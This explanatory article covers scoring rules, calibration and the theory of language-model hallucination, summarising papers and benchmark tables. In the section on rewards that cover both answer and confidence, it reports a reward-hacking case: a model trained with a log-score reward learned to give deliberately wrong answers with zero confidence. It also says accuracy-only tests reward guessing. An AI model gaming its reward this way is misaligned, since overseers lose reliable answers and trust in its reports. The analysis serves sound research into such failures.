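Label smoothing counters the push towards larger logits, because the training loss rises when a network becomes more certain than the smoothed target. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration got much worse after instruction tuning and that smoothing could help preserve it. Smoothing helped much less in some settings, which they attribute to the sizes of the network's hidden vector and vocabulary. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that smoothing could reduce calibration error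 for every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

Repetition may not be the only cause. The second of these papers points out that the examples used for instruction tuning often differ from the questions used to test calibration. A model can have a low loss on the tuning examples and still be badly calibrated on the test questions, whichever proper scoring rule its developers used.

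### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the tuned models' usual chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. OpenAI reported a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4 in 2023.

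Released chat models have usually gone through several kinds of training after pretraining, so it is hard to tell which kind causes miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained on example answers with log loss, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. The first two were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was badly miscalibrated.

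DPO also uses a log loss, but it scores the model's forecast of which of two responses people will prefer. A model can be calibrated about preferences and still give its most likely answer far too much probability. Overconfidence therefore depends on which forecast the loss scores, as well as on the shape of the loss.

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers directly encourages overconfidence. As with a loss of minus p, a model that is unsure between several answers gets the most reward on average by always giving the most likely one.

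A penalty for moving away from the original model limits this effect. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right the other 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart, so it starts out giving the answers in those proportions. Under GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, the first answer's probability rises to 92% with a penalty strength β of 0.1, and to almost 100% at the common setting of 0.001.

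Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, started from a version of Qwen3-4B that had already gone through reinforcement learning and trained it in three ways on the same seven tasks. For classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label as the model's confidence. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

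| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 |
| Example answers, log loss | 82.0% | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |

Using log loss to train on example answers removed most of the miscalibration. The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both slightly reduced average calibration error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that log loss can restore calibration after reinforcement learning than that reinforcement learning destroys it. The test questions also came from the tasks used in training, where log loss should do well.

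The difference mattered in a test where the models looked up documents whenever their confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. For the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. For the model retrained with log loss, the share rose from 2% to 84%.

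### Whether the Brier score would help

The Brier loss moves the network towards certainty more slowly than log loss does, because its gradient shrinks faster as the probability given to the correct label approaches 1. But it still rewards overfitting, since under every strictly proper rule the best forecast for a one-hot training label is certainty.

Suppose training changes only the difference between two logits, which starts at zero and moves in proportion to the slope of the loss. The gap between the training label's probability and 1 then shrinks roughly as 1/t under log loss, where t is the amount of training, and as 1/√(8t) under the Brier loss. At t = 10,000, the network trained with log loss gives the label a probability of 0.9999, and the one trained with the Brier loss gives it 0.996. If both networks are right on 90% of new examples, both are badly overconfident, and their calibration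 errors are almost the same. Stopping training early would make a bigger difference than changing the scoring rule.

Experiments with classifiers give only indirect evidence. In 2020 Like Hui and Mikhail Belkin found that networks trained with squared error generally matched or beat those trained with cross-entropy on language and speech tasks, while cross-entropy was slightly ahead on images. They compared accuracy, so their results don't show which loss gives better calibration.

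Focal loss, another alternative from image recognition, does reduce overconfidence. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the network's probability for the correct label and γ is positive, so examples the network already predicts well count for less. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* compares it with ordinary log loss on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. In each pair below, the first number is for log loss and the second for focal loss.

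| Dataset | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.36 / 1.81 | 94.6 / 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.19 / 1.77 | 76.8 / 75.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.54 / 1.57 | 64.5 / 62.9 |

Focal loss depends only on the probability of the correct label and isn't a plain logarithm, so by the uniqueness theorem it can't be proper when there are three or more classes. Its ideal forecast is less confident than the true probabilities. With two labels and γ = 2, a true probability of 0.9 leads to an ideal forecast of about 0.7. On a small dataset, this underconfidence can offset some of the overconfidence from overfitting. In pretraining, where base models are already close to calibrated, focal loss would probably make calibration worse. The success of focal loss therefore doesn't support using the Brier score, which has the same ideal forecast as log loss.

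The closest comparison for language models is Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiment, in which the log score led to better calibration than the Brier score, though only in later training on yes-or-no events. Other work, such as *ConfTuner* (2025), uses Brier losses to train the confidence that models state in words, a different task from predicting text.

Developers can also correct overconfidence without retraining. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by the temperature that minimizes log loss on held-out examples. In the two-label example above, when the logits differ by 8, a temperature of about 3.6 brings the confidence back to 0.9. The correction works less well when new questions differ from the held-out examples.

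## Whether log loss causes hallucination

A base model can be well calibrated and still make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Such plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, are much more common than spelling mistakes, although the same training produced both.

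The group, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published its full explanation in *Nature* the following year. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining makes a model guess at facts it could not learn, even if the training text contains no errors, and that developers then choose models with tests that reward guessing. The pretraining half of the argument uses a property of log loss that every strictly proper rule has at its optimum, so it is not a case against log loss in particular.

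### Telling valid text from errors

The argument compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. It assumes that there is a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts (V) and errors (E), and that the training text contains only valid ones. In the "is-it-valid" problem, a classifier has to judge whether a text is valid or an error. Half the time the text is drawn from the training distribution, and half the time it is an error picked at random.

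Any language model can act as this classifier. It accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's generated texts that are errors. If A is the set of texts the classifier accepts, δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to A and the true probability of A. δ measures one kind of miscalibration.

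The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error appears in the classification test with probability 1/(2|E|). These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

The other mistake is to reject a valid text. If rejected texts make up a share r of the training distribution, these mistakes add r/2 to the misclassification rate. The model generates texts from the rejected set with probability at least r − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability is on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is on errors, and adding the two parts gives the bound.

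Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, the training distribution always gives the right date, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. Since 364 of the dates are errors, the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. The classifier is therefore wrong half the time, δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

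A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If that answer counts as valid but never appears in the training distribution, δ is 1 and the bound is negative. A model that can't distinguish valid texts from errors can therefore avoid hallucinating, but only by being badly miscalibrated.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), estimated how often such ignorance occurs for arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

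The estimate comes from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays it states only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. The next statement we collect therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

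A model has no information about a birthday it never saw in training, so its classifier can do no better than chance. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by supposing that the right answers to unseen questions are chosen only after training. The misclassification rate is then at least about half the share of unseen facts. Doubling that bound gives a lower bound on the model's error rate, which is about the share of unseen facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

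The exact theorem subtracts three terms from the share of one-off facts: 2/364 for birthdays, the miscalibration δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With no miscalibration, the 20% becomes 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million, so the simple version of the claim is a good approximation only with a lot of data.

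The bound cannot be raised much. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in the data. On unseen questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response would appear in the text and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most about the share of one-off facts. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

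### How log loss makes δ small

The bound is useful only if training keeps δ small. Let p(A) be the model's probability for the accepted set and q(A) the true probability. Multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a number s, then divide all the probabilities by 1 + (s − 1)p(A) so that they add up to 1 again. The expected log loss changes by

log(1 + (s − 1)p(A)) − q(A) log s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p(A) − q(A), which has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a small rescaling lowers the loss, so a network that can rescale this way will have a δ close to zero once training settles. Proofs that proper losses lead to calibration use the same reasoning, and Kalai and colleagues note that a variety of losses have this effect.

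A low log loss does not by itself make a model hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its log loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats per document, which is about 0.005 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. But this model is badly miscalibrated, and training would soon correct it, because all of the extra loss comes from the first token.

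### The birthday question under other rules

Ignoring slight seasonal variation in births, all 365 dates are equally likely for a model that doesn't know a person's birthday. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the forecast with the best expected score therefore gives each date the same probability. A date sampled from this forecast is wrong 364 times in 365, whether the developer used log loss, the Brier score or the spherical score. The model guesses because it is trained to match text in which people state birthdays.

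How the model spreads its guesses over dates doesn't affect the error rate. A model that always answered "1 January" would be wrong 364 times in 365, averaged over people, the same as one that guessed dates at random. A scoring rule can therefore reduce these errors only by changing how often the model names a date or how many dates it learns.

How often a model should name a date depends on how often the training text does. Suppose that the answer to this question in the text is "I don't know" 90% of the time and the right date otherwise. A model that hasn't learned the date gets the best expected score under any of the rules by giving "I don't know" a probability of 90% and spreading the other 10% over the dates. It then hallucinates on about 10% of attempts. Always abstaining would eliminate these errors but worsen the expected score by an amount that depends on the rule. If the forecast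 gives the dates no probability, the expected score is infinitely worse under log loss and about 0.01 worse under the Brier score.

Softmax never gives an exact zero, so the table uses a probability of one in a million for the neglected option. The last two columns show how much each forecast's expected loss exceeds that of the best forecast a model can make without knowing the date.

| How often the text abstains | What the model does | Wrong answers | Extra log loss (nats) | Extra Brier loss |
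|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Abstains 90% of the time | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | Almost always abstains | 0.0001% | 1.06 | 0.010 |
| 10% | Abstains 10% of the time | 89.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Almost never abstains | 99.7% | 1.06 | 0.010 |

Under log loss, always abstaining raises the loss about 50 times as much as giving probability 0.6 to one of two equally likely tokens, but under the Brier score it raises the loss only half as much as that error does. The table treats each answer as a single outcome, but the results change little when training is at the token level. For example, if every date begins with one of twelve equally likely months, always abstaining raises the Brier loss at the first token by 0.011.

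The Brier score would not necessarily reduce hallucinations, because the last row shows that it penalizes a model that never abstains just as lightly. An imperfect model trained with the Brier score can neglect whichever response is rarer. People on the web usually write about a birthday only when they know it, so "I don't know" is probably the rarer response, and a Brier-trained model could well guess more often than one trained with log loss.

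The Brier score may also make rare facts harder to learn, because its correction is weak when the right token has low probability. If a network gives all 365 dates equal probability when it first encounters someone's birthday, and each date is one token, the correction to the right date's logit is 0.997 under log loss and 0.0055 under the Brier score. A network trained with the Brier score might therefore make more mistakes about facts it has seen only a few times. Shao and colleagues' comparison of rules for training from scratch doesn't test this, because it measured overlap with reference translations and summaries, not factual accuracy.

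### Miscalibration under a Brier loss on whole texts

Kalai and colleagues derive the slope only for log loss. The following calculation for the Brier score is not from their papers. Like their theorem, it treats a whole text as one outcome. B denotes all texts outside A.

Rescaling gives no simple result for the Brier score, because the slope weights each text's error by the model's probability for that text and can be zero even when δ isn't. It works better to move probability evenly, by adding t/|A| to the probability of every text in A and subtracting t/|B| from that of every text in B, assuming that no probability falls below zero.

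The expected Brier loss is Σ p(x)² − 2Σ p(x)q(x), so its slope in each probability p(x) is 2(p(x) − q(x)). Adding up the effects of the shift gives

2(p(A) − q(A))/|A| − 2(p(B) − q(B))/|B|

Since the probabilities add up to 1, p(B) − q(B) is the negative of p(A) − q(A). The size of the slope is therefore

2δ × (1/|A| + 1/|B|)

The slope of the Brier loss is zero only when δ is zero, so a model at its optimum still satisfies the hallucination bound with δ = 0, provided it can shift probability between the two sets. But the slope becomes tiny when both sets are large. A full correction moves probability δ between the sets and lowers the Brier loss by δ² × (1/|A| + 1/|B|). Under log loss, correcting p(A) by rescaling lowers the loss by at least 2δ² nats, however many texts the sets contain.

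For example, suppose A contains a million texts, B contains many more, and δ is 0.1. The slope is 0.1 under log loss and about 0.0000002 under Brier loss. Correcting the miscalibration reduces log loss by at least 0.02 nats but Brier loss by only 0.00000001. Multiplying the Brier loss by a large number wouldn't help, because it would increase the reward for correcting every other mistake by the same factor.

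In the abstention example, one set contains only "I don't know" and the other contains 365 dates. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.01 × (1 + 1/365) ≈ 0.010, the value in the table.

A Brier loss on whole texts therefore only weakly penalizes a large δ. If δ is large, the bound allows a lower hallucination rate but doesn't imply one, since a miscalibrated model can just as easily guess too often. In practice, a developer would use a token-level Brier loss, where the sets are much smaller and the penalty would be stronger.

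### What the bound leaves out

The theorem doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Academic papers tend to appear many times in training data, in bibliographies, indexes and their authors' web pages, so few of them should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. If so, the errors come from imperfect learning, which the choice of scoring rule could affect, and a theorem about one-off facts wouldn't show which rule is better.

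"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves a separate bound for poor models. When each question has exactly one correct answer among C choices and the model can't abstain, its error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that type can reach. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model's predictions for "her mind" and "his mind" are the same in both cases. If both beginnings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. This bound doesn't depend on δ and holds for any training loss.

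For other questions, the main bound is uninformative. A true-or-false question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side can't be above zero. The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

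Kalai and Vempala list further limitations of the original version. Real facts overlap, so someone who reads that Alexa Wilkins ate a sandwich at a restaurant also learns that she has eaten there. Their definition of calibration applies to facts instead of tokens, and for many language models it takes too much computation to measure. Their theoretical model allows only one fact per document, and hallucination might be less likely when documents contain several.

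None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for writing ordinary text. In this respect, the bound resembles the trade-off in mode covering. Kalai and colleagues cite Kalavasis and colleagues and Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

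### Tests that reward guessing

Training after pretraining could teach chatbots to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores higher on average if p is above 0. Training with minus p as the loss, or for pass@1, creates the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its grading instructions might still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

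A test can discourage guessing by subtracting L points for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a 1-point penalty and 75% for a 3-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it.

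They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They gave two OpenAI models the questions either alone or with an instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
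| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. Adding one instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers from 21% to 77% without changing its parameters. Whatever loss OpenAI used in pretraining, it did not by itself determine how often this model would hallucinate.

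The main case study tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows average scores without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
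| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

On an ordinary accuracy test, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it raised every score. The check worked differently in the middle column. Only correct answers count there, so instead of abstaining, the model picked the better of its two answers. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

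The study shows that accuracy tests make a useful technique look bad. It doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination results from developers trying to score well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues infer that effect from the attention that accuracy scores get. They also acknowledge that real users rarely say how harmful a mistake would be, so a model that follows stated penalties well may still guess too often in ordinary use.

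Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, accepts the diagnosis but not the remedy, arguing that a threshold ignores how a model splits the rest of its probability between wrong answers and "I don't know". Suppose two models give the right answer a probability of 40%. One gives 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", and the other gives 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know". Burns subtracts the probability of wrong answers from that of the right one and multiplies the result by 1 minus the probability of "I don't know", so the first model scores −0.19 and the second 0.12. In tests of six models on twelve adapted benchmarks, every model had a negative score on half of the benchmarks.

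Burns's score isn't a proper scoring rule, and he doesn't intend it to be one. A model that is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another gets its best expected score by assigning 100% probability to the first. Training directly on this score would encourage overconfidence whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests models on difficult factual questions from several fields and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. When it introduced the test in November 2025, the firm argued that grading without penalties gives models and the companies that train them a reason to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). At the time, all but three of the models it had tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

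Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct, including refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 4% and 11%.

These hallucination rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. A model that answers more questions correctly can have a higher hallucination rate and still give fewer wrong answers in total.

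The rates also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. That figure is only roughly comparable with Gemini 4 Argon's 4%, because Artificial Analysis removed some of the easier questions in October 2026.

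Outsiders can't be certain whether the pretraining loss contributed to these differences, because Google did not disclose how it trained Gemini 3 Pro, and the pretraining losses of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon aren't public either. Log loss is the standard choice, and if all these models used it, the spread in their rates, from 4% to 92%, must have other causes. The most likely cause is training that teaches a model when to abstain, since an instruction alone could move GPT-5-mini's rate across most of that range.

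## Whether the choice of rule bears on honesty

Whether a chatbot that invents a birthday is being dishonest depends on what honesty means. In the literature on scoring rules, a forecast is honest if it matches the forecaster's own probabilities. Researchers who study chatbots often want a chatbot's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often its answers are right. In everyday speech, honest people assert only what they believe.

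A speaker can meet one of these standards and fail another. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecast isn't honest if she has seen storm clouds and expects a downpour. Someone who believes a myth and repeats it with complete confidence is sincere but badly calibrated. And a language model's forecast can be honest even when it predicts that the next sentence of a text will be false.

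### Honest forecasts of false text

Pretraining scores forecasts of text, so a strictly proper rule favours honest forecasts of what people write, whether or not what they write is true. Suppose 80% of the texts that continue a sentence about the brain say that people use only 10% of it, and the other 20% correct this myth. Suppose also that a network could infer from the rest of its training data that the myth has only a 5% chance of being true. The table gives the expected scores for forecasting the myth at 80% and at 5%.

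| Probability given to the myth | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, its share of the texts | −0.500 | 0.680 | 0.825 |
| 5%, its chance of being true | −2.407 | −0.445 | 0.242 |

All three rules strongly favour the forecast that reproduces the myth. A model that samples from this forecast states the myth 80% of the time, and better training only brings a model closer to that rate.

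In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models imitate misconceptions more closely. More recent models still have trouble judging how likely their answers to these questions are to be right. *ConfTuner* tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found calibration errors between 0.38 and 0.57 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.19 to 0.43 on ordinary trivia. Those models had been trained further after pretraining, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the errors.

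The forecast also depends on the context. If careful reference works seldom repeat the myth, a model that has learned this will assign the myth a lower probability in a text that looks like a reference work. Later training can build on this by teaching the model to answer every question as a careful source would.

The choice of rule could matter for honesty when the truth is unpopular. Log loss penalizes the neglect of rare text more than the bounded rules do, so it puts more pressure on an imperfect network to retain rarely stated claims, whether true or false.

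### Scoring a model's confidence in its answer

A developer can make the training objective depend on whether answers are right by changing what the model forecasts. The model answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be right, and the training program scores that probability against an answer key. Under a strictly proper rule, the model gets its best expected score by stating the real chance that its answer matches the key. If the key contains a myth, the model learns to be confident in it.

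*ConfTuner* does this with what it calls a tokenized Brier score. The model writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the loss is

Σ pᵢ (y − i/100)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 66.7% chance of being right. The expected loss from writing i is 0.222 plus the square of the gap between i/100 and 0.667, so the model does best by always writing 67. Like minus p, this loss pushes all the probability onto one token, but here that is the aim.

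The log score wouldn't work in this formula without a change. Writing 0 for a right answer would give infinite loss, and softmax always gives the "0" token some probability, so the expected loss would be infinite whatever the model did.

The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, then tested them on four other datasets. Each pair of numbers gives the calibration error before and after training.

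| Model | HotpotQA | School maths | Trivia | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 / 0.04 | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.35 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.57 / 0.27 |

Some of what the models learned carried over to questions about misconceptions, but the errors on TruthfulQA remained large. The loss also trains the stated confidence, not the answer, so a model may keep repeating a myth with lower stated confidence.

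Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the log score instead, as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their model, a version of Llama-3-8B, answers a trivia question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is the logarithm of the stated confidence if the answer is right, and of 1 minus the confidence if it is wrong. To avoid infinite penalties, they keep the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 in this calculation.

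They measured calibration error and AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The pairs show results before and after training.

| Test | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.86 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.45 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.66 |
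| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.64 |

The gains carried over to medical questions but only partly to CommonsenseQA, where the model became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones but no better calibrated. Its accuracy on trivia stayed at 63%.

These two projects used different models and training methods, so they can't show which rule is better. A side experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), is a closer comparison. They trained separate networks to judge a finished model's answers, using either log loss or squared error. When the networks were trained on HotpotQA, log loss had the lower calibration error, both on HotpotQA (0.07 against 0.09) and on six other datasets (0.24 against 0.33). When they were trained on maths, both rules had an error of 0.10 on maths, but squared error had the lower error on five other datasets (0.27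 against 0.33). Neither rule was consistently better when the answers were fixed.

### When the reward covers the answer as well

The choice matters more if the same reward trains both the answer and the confidence. Damani and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer and add the score of the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p honestly. With minus the squared error as the score, the expected reward is

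p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p²

With the log score, it is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is p minus the entropy of the outcome in nats.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

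With squared error, a better answer always has a higher expected reward. With the log score, a sincere attempt has a negative expected reward if its chance of success is below about 0.65. The model can avoid this by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, for a reward of exactly 0. If the sincere attempt's chance of success is below 0.27, a small improvement in the answer lowers the expected reward.

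A model that deliberately gives wrong answers and states zero confidence in them is perfectly calibrated, because the answers are never right. Its stated confidence is also an honest forecast. But the model does not believe the answers it gives, and testing for calibration or honest forecasting would not reveal this.

The bowl-shaped function G that defines a scoring rule explains the difference. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected score is G(p), so its expected reward is p + G(p). This reward rises with p everywhere only if G never falls faster than 1 point per unit of p. The slope of G is the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one. For squared error, the slope is 2p − 1, which is never below −1, but for the log score it is log(p/(1 − p)), which falls without limit as p approaches zero. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded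 rule works if the reward for a right answer is large enough. For the spherical score, 1 point is enough.

Giving the log score less weight reduces the problem. The table shows the chance of success below which a deliberately wrong answer does better than a sincere one, and the most a model can gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

| Weight on the log score | Wrong answer pays below | Largest gain |
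|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.0045 |
| 0.1 | 0.00012 | 0.0000045 |

For a small weight w, the threshold is about e^(1 − 1/w), which is never zero, but at a weight of 0.1 the incentive is too small to matter in most training. Limiting the stated confidence can remove the incentive completely, because it makes the log score bounded. With a range of 1% to 99%, for example, there is no incentive at any weight up to about 0.22.

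### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues tested rewards based on the log score and squared error in a guessing game. Each round had five options with hidden probabilities, and the model saw up to five past draws before predicting the next one. The prompt also allowed the model to answer −1, which was never correct, and report zero confidence. After training with the log score, the model answered −1 in nearly every round, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration error was 0.00. The model trained with squared error predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02.

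The collapse didn't happen on HotpotQA, where the log version answered 59.5% of questions correctly and the squared-error version 62.1%. Their calibration errors were 0.07 and 0.03 respectively. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt may matter too, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes tries, and the instructions for the guessing game suggested the evasive answer.

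A bounded rule still needs the point for correctness. With squared error alone, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is as high for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers trained a model's whole response on this reward, but stayed at 62.0% when they trained only the confidence and the analysis before it.

The full method did well. The table compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. Both started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

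| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, correctness and squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

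The extra term hardly affected accuracy and roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, to 0.21, which is still large. On those tasks, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

For agents that work through many steps, there is also the question of what event the confidence refers to. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) score the probability of eventually completing the task that an agent reports after each step. They prove that a weighted sum of strictly proper scores has its best expected value when all of these reports are honest.

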